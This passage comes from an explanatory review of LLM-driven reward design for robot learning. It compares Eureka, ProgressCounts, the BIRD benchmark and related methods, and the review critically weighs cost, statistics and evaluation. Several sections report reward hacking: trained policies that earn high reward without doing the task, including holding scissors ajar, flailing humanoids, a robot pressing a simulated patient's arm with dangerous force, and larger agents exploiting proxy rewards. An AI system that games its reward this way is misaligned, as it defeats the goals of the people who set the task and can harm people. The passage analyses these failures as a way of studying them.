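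The final evaluation shifts the ratio in the other direction, because each method trains five policies to measure its chosen reward. The table assumes that all five are new runs.

| What is counted, per task | Eureka | ProgressCounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in one search | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| One search and five final runs | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| Candidates in all five searches | 400 | 4 | 100 |
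| All five searches and five final runs | 405 | 9 | 45 |

Someone who only wants a working policy can skip the final evaluation, so only the first and third rows matter to them. The saving also depends on the target performance. Sarukkai and colleagues note on their project page that Eureka needs 48 candidates to match the human-written rewards. ProgressCounts exceeds that level with four, so Eureka needs 12 times as many candidates for this target (60 times with the restarts).

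### Advantages that ProgressCounts had

Sarukkai and colleagues took Eureka's scores from the earlier paper instead of running it again, so the two methods differ in more than their use of progress functions.

Eureka used GPT-4 from March 2023, while ProgressCounts used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. The choice of model can greatly affect the results. When Gao and colleagues ran Eureka on Isaac Gym with two newer models, it did clearly better with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini.

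ProgressCounts also had the helper library, which showed the model that distances and angles were likely to be useful. Eureka's model had to work out its own measurements from the simulator code.

The task descriptions differ too. Ma and colleagues used the official ones where they could, and some of these are vague or wrong. The success test for Swing Cup checks only the target orientation, which the ProgressCounts prompt mentions. Eureka's prompt omits it and gives the task as having two hands "hold and swing the cup together". For Bottle Cap, Eureka's prompt describes one hand holding the bottle while the other opens it, whereas the ProgressCounts prompt gives the goal as moving the cap away from the bottle, which is what the test measures. For Door Open Inward, Eureka's prompt describes closing an open door, although the test requires the two handles to be more than 0.5 metres apart.

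These differences could explain part of the saving. A fairer test would give GPT-4 Turbo the same library and descriptions, ask it for four ordinary reward functions, and compare the best of those with ProgressCounts. Sarukkai and colleagues did not run this test. A better prompt alone seems unlikely to account for a factor of 20 or more, but without the test it is unclear how much of the saving comes from progress functions and counting.

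### The results task by task

The table lists the success rates from the ProgressCounts paper, ordered by the difference between the two methods. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over five training runs, which the Eureka paper does not report.

| Task | ProgressCounts | Eureka | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle Cap | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.32 | +0.62 |
| Grasp and Place | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.50 | +0.49 |
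| Swing Cup | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.66 | +0.31 |
| Pour Water (Kettle) | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.89 | +0.10 |
| Catch Underarm | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 0.67 | +0.09 |
| Door Open Inward | 0.07 ± 0.15 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Catch Abreast | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| Two Catch Underarm | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Hand Over | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.92 | +0.01 |
| Door Close Inward | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
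| Catch Over to Underarm | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Switch | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Door Open Outward | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Door Close Outward | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Push Block | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Pen | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| Block Stack | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Re-Orientation | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.28 |
| Lift Underarm | 0.22 ± 0.24 | 0.70 | −0.48 |
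| **Average** | **0.59** | **0.56** | **+0.04** |

Sarukkai and colleagues report that ProgressCounts performs 4% better, meaning 4 percentage points. This lead is too small to show that ProgressCounts trains better policies. It varies so much from task to task that the average has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the lead. Without the Bottle Cap task, the lead shrinks to half a percentage point.

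ProgressCounts matches or beats Eureka on 13 of the 20 tasks. Four of the 13 are ties, including Switch, where neither method ever succeeds. The paper gives two figures for ProgressCounts on Pour Water, 0.99 and 0.83. The count of 13 uses 0.99. If 0.83 is right, Eureka wins that task and the count falls to 12.

ProgressCounts clearly lost on two tasks, and the two failures look different. On Re-Orientation, in which each hand must turn an object to a target angle, all five ProgressCounts policies failed almost completely. On Lift Underarm, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some runs must have learned to lift the pot while others did not. ProgressCounts tries each progress function only once before choosing, so it can easily pick the wrong one on a task like this. The results on Door Open Inward are similarly uneven and would fit one policy that succeeded about a third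 of the time and four that never did.

On average, ProgressCounts does about as well as Eureka with far fewer runs, which is a narrower claim than the abstract makes. Eureka's larger search did better at lifting a pot, so the average does not support using ProgressCounts for every task.

### Spending the budget on longer runs

A method that needs few candidates can train each one for longer. Sarukkai and colleagues tried this on Two Catch Underarm, a task in which two hands throw objects to each other at the same time. They trained four policies for 2 billion steps each, the same 8-billion-step total as 80 runs of 100 million. The best policy succeeded in 55% of attempts and was still improving when training ended. With 100 million steps per policy, ProgressCounts had reached only 3%.

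The 55% comes from the best of four runs, not an average of five. The comparison with other rewards is also incomplete, because the paper states that the baselines had no success within a budget of 2 billion steps but does not make clear whether this includes one long run on Eureka's best reward. If Eureka's budget was spread over many short runs, longer training could explain some of the difference.

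The experiment also shows a risk in searching with short runs. After 100 million steps, a reward that will eventually work can look almost the same as one that never will, so a search that ranked candidates at that point could easily discard the one that works.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the ProgressCounts results. When Gao and colleagues reran Eureka on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, it again did poorly on Bottle Cap and Grasp and Place, the two tasks where ProgressCounts beat it by the most. Eureka's low scores on those tasks in the original paper were therefore probably not just bad luck. But Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a weak model, and did not run ProgressCounts.

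*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026. BIRD is the broadest independent comparison of reward-search methods. It implements 14 published methods in one shared program, so methods that make the same choice run the same code. It includes neither ProgressCounts nor Bi-DexHands, but it can still show how much other methods gain from their training runs with the same budget.

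### Six methods on one budget

The researchers compared six of the 14 methods on 21 simulated tasks:

- ten tasks for a robot arm from Meta-World
- five movement and control tasks from Gym MuJoCo, such as hopping and swimming
- four tasks from Assistax, in which a robot assists a person, for example with feeding
- walking and crawling with a humanoid robot from HumanoidBench.

Each search had five rounds of eight candidate rewards, all written by Claude Opus 5. Within each benchmark, all the methods used the same learning algorithm and settings. Each policy trained for 1 million steps, or 20 million on Assistax, which has a faster simulator. The researchers ran ten searches per task for each method on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and five on the other two benchmarks.

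Equal budgets meant changing most of the methods. This table compares the number of candidates in the published settings with the number of policies trained in BIRD:

| Method | Published search | Policies trained in BIRD | How it ranks candidates in BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 5 rounds of 16 | 40 | Reference reward |
| RF-Agent | 11 rounds of 8 | 40 | Reference reward |
| REvolve | 7 rounds of 16 | 40 | Reference reward |
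| R\* | 5 rounds of 16 | 40 | Reference reward |
| RDA | 5 rounds of 4 | 40 | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| CARD | 3 rounds of 1 | 4 | No ranking |

(On Meta-World, a success test takes the place of the reference reward.)

REvolve did best on three of the four benchmarks and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. The other methods' confidence intervals overlapped too much to rank them consistently. The halved budget may have hurt some methods more than others, so the results do not show how the methods would compare with the full budget. REvolve did well even though the researchers also cut its separate populations from 13 to three.

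The same number of steps can take very different amounts of computing time. The paper's totals imply that an average search on one graphics card took about 7.5 hours for Assistax and 24 hours for HumanoidBench, although the Assistax search used 20 times as many steps. Each step in the humanoid tasks therefore took about 60 times as long. Comparisons between methods, such as a ratio of 20 to 1, are most reliable when both methods use the same simulator and learning algorithm, as ProgressCounts and Eureka did.

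#### CARD on a tenth of the steps

CARD wrote one reward per round and trained only four policies per search, so it used about a tenth as many training steps as the other methods. It did worse than those methods on Meta-World and MuJoCo, but by less than the researchers expected from the difference in training. They take this as a sign that trying more candidates per round brings diminishing returns.

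The comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget, because CARD differs from the other methods in more than its budget. For example, it keeps the whole conversation in the prompt and allows up to ten repairs to faulty code, while Eureka allows none in BIRD. CARD's test of whether a reward ranks successes above failures had no effect on MuJoCo, because there was no success test to label the attempts.

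### Many candidates or many rounds

The researchers tested the budget more directly by running only Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks, with 80 candidates divided into rounds in different ways. At one extreme, the language model wrote all 80 in a single round without feedback. At the other, it wrote one candidate at a time and revised it over 80 rounds.

In the first comparison, made after 16 candidates, the arrangements' results differed little on seven of the ten tasks. On the three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback helped there.

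With all 80 candidates, feedback no longer showed an advantage. A single round of 80 scored 0.01 higher on average than five rounds of 16, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.02. On the three tasks with the most room for improvement, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Generating more candidates in the early rounds than in the later ones, or the reverse, also made little difference.

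Ma and colleagues had found the opposite with fewer candidates. Their 32 first drafts did worse than two rounds of 16. Claude Opus 5 may write better first drafts than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which would leave less for feedback to improve. Many of the Meta-World tasks are also so easy that nearly every arrangement solves them. Two-handed tasks might still benefit from revision.

If feedback adds little, a single large round has a practical advantage because all of its policies can train at the same time. Eighty successive rounds need the same number of steps but take much longer on a large cluster. ProgressCounts also uses a single round, in which GPT-4 Turbo writes four progress functions independently, without feedback on how well they perform.

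### Which design choices help

Papers on reward search often credit their results to a new feature. To test such features outside the methods they came from, the BIRD researchers tried each of 30 design choices in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and ran five searches for each combination. To put easy and difficult tasks on a common scale, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the original methods' scores on that task.

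Only four choices clearly helped:

- **Keeping the best checkpoint by the candidate's own reward.** A policy can get worse late in training. This choice evaluates the saved version that earned the most reward, not the final one.
- **Summarising the feedback** before giving it to the language model.
- **Using task success as the score** by which the search judges candidates.
- **Including the last four turns** of the conversation in the prompt.

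None of these adds a training run. Keeping the best checkpoint requires no task score, because it uses the reward the policy is already training on.

The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. They include starting from the best earlier policy, keeping separate populations, and asking the model to explain its design before writing the code. They also include feedback on the separate reward components, although Ma and colleagues found that Eureka did worse without it. Both results can be right because they come from different tasks and language models.

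A choice with an uncertain effect may still be useful. With only nine tasks, a modest benefit could be hard to detect, and a choice that helps on one kind of task may do nothing on another. The four positive results also need some caution, because even if none of the 30 choices had any real effect, about one of them would look helpful by chance at 95% intervals.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

The researchers then combined simple choices into a new method. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, usually changing one choice or a small group at a time. The result, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

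1. The language model describes its design before writing the reward.
2. The search keeps the checkpoint that did best on the candidate's own reward.
3. The vision-language model that judges the policies gives a score on a continuous scale.
4. The judge receives information about the simulator's state as well as images.
5. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

ERA-S is the same method except that, like most of the other methods in BIRD, it ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's rating.

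On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. The researchers then ranked all eight methods on the 21 tasks by comparing every search of one method with every search of another on the same task. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of REvolve. Both methods still led when the researchers left out all seven tasks they had used at any point during development, so tuning on those tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

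One of the 21 tasks was too easy to separate the methods. On the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average score on nine and ERA-U on three, and the two tied for highest on one. Older methods were best on the remaining seven. These counts don't measure how large the wins were.

Like RDA, both ERA methods start each policy from the best one found so far. A policy from the fifth round may therefore build on up to 5 million steps of training, while a policy in REvolve starts from scratch and gets 1 million. All the searches use the same total number of steps, but starting from an earlier policy could give the ERA methods an advantage unrelated to better rewards. This cannot explain why ERA-U beats RDA, which also starts from earlier policies. Doing so also had no clear benefit in the test of 30 choices, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the ERA methods do better.

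#### The cost of finding the recipe

Developing ERA-U took far more training than using it does. The published figures for the 24 configurations add up to roughly 7 billion environment steps, about as many as 180 ordinary searches at 40 million steps each. The figure for a single search does not include this development work, but a user with a new task does not have to repeat it, just as a ProgressCounts user does not have to rewrite the helper library for every task.

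Some of the discarded configurations used much less training than RDA. One stopped a run early when the candidate's own reward indicated that more training was not worthwhile. It used 10.7 million steps per search and scored 0.13 higher than RDA (interval 0.02 to 0.23). A version without early stopping used 24.8 million steps and did no better than RDA.

Each of these figures comes from only three searches per task, and both versions had help that RDA did not. They used recordings of Meta-World's scripted expert to check each reward before training, and showed the language model how the reward scored those recordings. The check saved no training, because it rejected none of about 600 candidates. A gentler stopping rule, tested with up to five searches per task, used 19.4 million steps and scored about the same as RDA. Early stopping can therefore cut training by half or more on these tasks,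 but the researchers left it out of ERA-U and did not study efficiency separately.

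## Where automated reward design fails

A policy trained on a generated reward function may learn nothing, or it may collect a lot of reward without doing the task. A search usually detects both problems after a training run, because the task score stays low. But if the policy reaches a high task score through unwanted behaviour, the search does not detect the failure.

### Rewards that teach nothing and rewards that policies exploit

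*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often two of these problems occur in the rewards that Eureka and URDP generated for the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. URDP (Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process) is the method that leaves the weights to a separate optimiser.

The paper defines *optimisation collapse* as training in which the reward gives no useful signal and both the total reward and the success rate stay near zero throughout. It defines *specification gaming* as a policy earning a high reward but failing the task.

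| Share of generated rewards | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation collapse | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Specification gaming | 10.4% | 4.7% |

At these rates, a Eureka search with 80 candidates would include about 17 rewards that taught the policy nothing and eight that the policy exploited. Nearly a third of the training runs would produce no useful policy. The rates cover all generated rewards, so they do not measure how often a search ends with a bad one.

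The paper gives an example of each problem. In Lift Underarm, two hands must lift a pot to a target position, and a language model may reward the pot's upward speed. That speed changes rapidly as the hands touch the pot, and according to the researchers this noise prevented learning, even though speed seems relevant to lifting. GPT-4 Turbo made a similar mistake when it added the object's speed to a progress function for Catch Underarm. In Scissors, the model's reward function rewarded the policy for having the scissors open, so the policy held them slightly open and collected reward at every step without finishing the task.

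*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit.

The percentages are rough estimates, because "near zero" and "high" leave room for judgement. The researchers were also testing methods that compete with their own new one. Two of them, Yang Yang and Miao Xin, co-wrote the paper on one of the competing methods. The researchers give no matching percentages for the new method.

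#### Searches that go backwards

Revising a bad reward does not always improve it. In the URDP paper, Yang and colleagues reported that Eureka's results got worse during the search on 23% of Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 1% for URDP. There are only nine of these tasks, so the percentages probably count runs or rounds. In three quarters of the cases where Eureka got worse, the language model had changed only the reward's weights. On one task, it kept switching between the same few settings and made no progress.

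Eureka returns the best reward from any round, so a bad revision wastes training but doesn't make the final result worse. Repeated bad revisions do, however, leave fewer chances to find a better reward. With the same number of training runs, URDP averaged a 67.5% success rate on Bi-DexHands, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. This supports letting an optimiser set the weights, although the comparison comes from the paper that introduced URDP.

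### Removing misleading terms before training

The remedy in *Causal Reward World Models* is to find out in advance which quantities affect success:

1. The researchers took about 140 reward functions that Eureka and URDP had written for 14 Bi-DexHands tasks. They split these into common terms, such as object position and contact force.
2. They trained policies with 30 different sets of weights for each reward function, which took 4,200 training runs. They recorded each policy's task score and how the quantities changed from step to step.
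3. They used this data to build a causal graph, in which arrows connect quantities to one another and to the task score.
4. For a new task, the language model receives the graph with an instruction to give zero weight to any term that has no path to the score.

The model then writes 16 reward functions in a single round, without revising them. On the six Bi-DexHands tasks left out of the graph, the policies averaged 85% success. They reached 87% on Lift Underarm, where ProgressCounts had done badly.

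The average fell to 9% when the language model guessed the graph from the task description and the list of observations, without the training data. Removing any one of three parts of the method for building the graph reduced the average to between 35% and 38%.

Building the graph took 4,200 training runs, equivalent to more than 50 full Eureka searches. The researchers estimate that these runs took about 50 hours on eight graphics cards. If each new task needs 16 runs to find the best candidate, the graph saves 64 runs per task compared with Eureka. It would take about 66 tasks to make up for those 4,200 runs, provided the tasks involve the same kinds of quantities. A task with liquids or soft objects would require new data.

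The graph also uses the task score to define success. If a term helps a policy exploit a flawed score, the graph may treat that term as useful.

### High scores for behaviour nobody wanted

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether high-scoring policies behaved as people intended. Two of the authors watched 257 clips of trained policies on 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated each clip on five-point scales for completion (how fully the policy achieved the task) and naturalness (how closely its behaviour matched what they expected). They did not rate naturalness on the MuJoCo tasks.

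The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the rank correlation between them.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

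The score predicted success well on Meta-World, where a robot arm does simple jobs such as opening a drawer. But it was a poor predictor of whether people thought the policy had done the task on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid must walk or crawl.

#### Flailing, hopping and rocking

Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The policies flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling normally. Across all HumanoidBench clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

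Reinforcement learning often finds strange policies, so the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand to check whether training was to blame. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both scored about as high on the reference reward as the trained policies. The problem is therefore at least partly the reference reward itself, and optimizing that reward better would not fix it.

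Unnatural movement is not always a problem. Someone who only needs a robot to cross a room may not mind how it walks, as long as it is safe and does not damage itself.

A more serious failure occurred in the Assistax benchmark, where a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The same policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences, so checking that reward could have revealed the problem.

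#### How far to trust the ratings

Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose. They agreed fairly well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. These figures come from the clips that both people rated, only 24 for completion and 17 for naturalness.

The correlations for individual benchmarks are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The researchers present their result mainly as a negative one that most people would accept. That seems reasonable for a humanoid that hops backwards, but the study cannot show how common such failures are. Only 11 of the 75 clips that the raters considered largely successful had low naturalness ratings.

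### Judging policies without a task score

Without a task score, RDA and ERA-U rely on a vision-language model to evaluate images. ERA-U still ranked second in BIRD, but that model's errors depend on how good the policy is.

BIRD compares completion ratings from people and from Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark scores. People's ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average for low-, medium- and high-scoring policies alike. Claude's ratings were about as close to the scores as people's on low-scoring policies and slightly closer on medium-scoring ones, but on high-scoring policies they differed by about 0.42 on average. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good.

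Some of these differences may reflect sound judgement, because the benchmark gives high scores to policies that make humanoids flail. But people also disliked those policies, and their ratings were still closer to the benchmark scores overall.

Images also leave out information. A picture of a robot touching an arm does not show how hard it is pressing. Even the human raters overestimated success on Assistax, because the robot's arm reached the patient and looked plausible, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool made contact. In some clips, the camera angle hid the outcome, but the vision-language model gave a score anyway. People noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. They also found mistakes in some task descriptions.

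*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge any measurements the task depends on, such as speed. Human review can also help, but checking only the ratings people are unsure about may miss many errors. Low-confidence human ratings were slightly closer to the benchmark scores than medium-confidence ones, although the difference was too small to be reliable.

### Moving from simulation to a real robot

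One way round Eureka's need for exact simulator measurements is to train the policy in simulation and then run it on a real robot.

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with a four-legged robot and a robot hand. They point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. A search based on that score therefore tends to favour rewards without safety penalties.

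DrEureka makes two additions to Eureka. The first is a safety instruction in the prompt. For a four-legged robot that should run at 2 metres per second, the instruction specifies a steady torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. GPT-4 then includes these requirements in the reward and sets their weights.

The second addition is *domain randomisation*, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. DrEureka changes one property at a time to find the range in which an initial policy still works. Given these limits, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and a range for each. It writes 16 sets of ranges, and DrEureka trains a separate policy with each.

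The researchers tested the policies on a real five-metre track:

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |

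Without a safety instruction or domain randomisation, Eureka's policy could not walk on the real robot. With only the safety instruction added, the robot averaged 1.21 metres per second, which is strong evidence that the instruction helped.

The evidence that GPT-4 wrote a better reward than the human designers is weaker. With human-designed randomisation, the two rewards produced almost the same average speed (1.35 and 1.32). Most of DrEureka's lead therefore seems to come from its choice of randomisation ranges. The human-designed system had also trained for a range of speeds, while DrEureka trained for the 2 metres per second used in the test.

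On the robot hand, the task was to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, against 3.24 for the human design, but they dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. The best DrEureka policy reached 9.39 radians without dropping the cube. Ma and colleagues found it by testing all 16 policies on the real hand, and they acknowledge that DrEureka has no method for choosing the best one beforehand. Such testing could be dangerous on a larger robot.

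A safety instruction also depends on someone thinking of the relevant risks. The scratching robot, for example, would need an instruction about force.

#### Testing a reward without running a policy

*Causal Reward World Models* also includes a real-robot experiment, but people controlled the robot remotely and the paper's policies never ran on it. The tasks were picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors. For each task, the researchers recorded 25 successes and 25 failures, then checked how often a generated reward function gave a successful attempt a higher average reward than a failed one.

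The rewards written with the causal graph ranked 94.5% to 99.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 47.9% to 62.5% for those written without it and 50% for random guessing. The graph helped the language model write rewards that distinguish success from failure. But a reward too sparse to learn from would also pass this test, as it would CARD's test of stored attempts, so the results do not show that a robot could learn the tasks from these rewards.

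### Familiar benchmarks and unfamiliar tasks

The BIRD researchers list as a limitation that the language models may have seen their public benchmarks during training.

The EPIC distance between generated rewards and the withheld reference rewards provides relevant but inconclusive evidence. This distance ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. It is 0 for rewards that lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD had a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

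When a generated reward resembles the reference reward, the language model may have remembered parts of the reference, or there may be only a few sensible ways to reward a robot for a task such as opening a drawer. Rewards closer to the reference did not perform better, as the correlation between a reward's distance from the reference and its rank within its task was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo. Even if the model did remember the reference rewards, that may not explain the results.

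The six test tasks in *Causal Reward World Models* were new to the causal graph, but they came from Bi-DexHands, published in 2022. The language model was a late-2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, so its training data may have included them. However, when the same model wrote rewards without the graph, success rates were near zero on several difficult tasks, so anything it had memorized was not enough to solve them.

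In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the human-designed ranges for physical properties by withholding the limits for each property. If it had, it should still have been able to suggest reasonable ranges. Instead, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so jerkily or dangerously that they were recorded as covering no distance. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised the ranges, but it does not test whether GPT-4 had seen similar reward functions.

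#### Walking on a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test by using DrEureka to train the four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward function or randomisation settings. The simulator could not reproduce the soft, bouncy ball, so they modelled it as a rigid object.

In the laboratory, the robot stayed on a real ball for 15.4 seconds on average while loosely strapped to a person who could support it if it fell. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it stayed on for more than four minutes and coped with grass, pavements and a deflating ball.

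People still provided some of the reward design. The prompt asked for penalties on unsafe or jerky movements and gave a suitable weight, 0.00001, for any penalty on motor torque. The experiment shows that a language model can help produce a working reward for an unfamiliar real-world task, but not how often this succeeds. Because there was no human-designed system for comparison, it also does not show whether an expert would do better.

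### Whether stronger optimisation makes the problem worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when more capable agents train on flawed rewards. They built nine of these *proxy* rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy replaced a true reward during training, and the researchers used the true reward only for evaluation.

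In experiments that varied the size of the policy network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, larger networks often earned more of the proxy reward but less of the true reward. The true reward fell in five of nine cases, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was to reduce the average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Traffic on the motorway then moved faster, so the average speed rose, but the stopped car never finished its journey and the average journey time increased.

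Sudden changes like this are hard to predict from tests on weaker agents. They could also affect reward searches that use short training runs, since a reward might work well during the search and fail only when a policy trains for longer. In Riverraid, for example, longer training on one proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level.

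Pan and colleagues made the rewards flawed on purpose, so five cases out of nine does not estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. They also made the agents more capable, while automated reward design mainly strengthens the search for rewards. Both increase optimization against the measure used to judge success, but evidence about more capable agents does not directly apply to a stronger search for rewards.

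The BIRD paper hypothesises, but does not test, that stronger reward-design methods will widen the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the goal or feedback. None of its methods, including the stronger ERA-U and ERA-S, produced policies that were consistently successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench. This does not show that the stronger methods produced less natural policies than the weaker ones.

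Higher scores generally went with more natural behaviour across the clips, with a correlation of 0.47. The gap between score and naturalness could still widen at the highest scores, where a policy may have to exploit flaws in the benchmark to score any higher. A direct test would compare the naturalness of policies from weak and strong searches on the same tasks.

### Adding human judgement

Human comments can correct a score that misses something important, as they did for Eureka's running humanoid, but someone has to watch a newly trained policy after each revision.

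Muslimani and colleagues developed a way to check a reward function against human preferences before training a policy. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the reward function ranks the same examples by their expected return. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ counts those that only the person ties. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

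Suppose a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who completes 90% of trips safely and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the car to stay parked. The safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the risky driver form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so their Kendall rank correlation is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

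#### Two user studies

In one study, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for an environment with food and water. They picked the better one 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and an expert's ranking of 12 examples, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient. With the coefficients, their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

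Participants only had to choose between two finished functions, which is easier than designing a reward. The expert's ranking also came from the true task score, which would not exist for many real tasks.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 15 pairs of clips. All eleven practitioners could see the return that their reward gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient.

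Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The average and standard error for the five people without the coefficient are consistent with one person's reward working almost every time and the other four people's rewards never working.

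Participants who used the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which automatically trains a reward model to agree with human preferences. A learning algorithm cannot use a count of correct pairs to determine which small changes would help, so Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function of the difference between two returns. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, it matched or outperformed the standard way of learning a reward from preferences.

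The coefficient does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from. Potential-based shaping can make learning much faster, but adding it leaves the coefficient unchanged if the compared examples start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient also covers only the behaviour in the examples. If no example includes a humanoid hopping backwards, a reward that favours this could still get a perfect coefficient.
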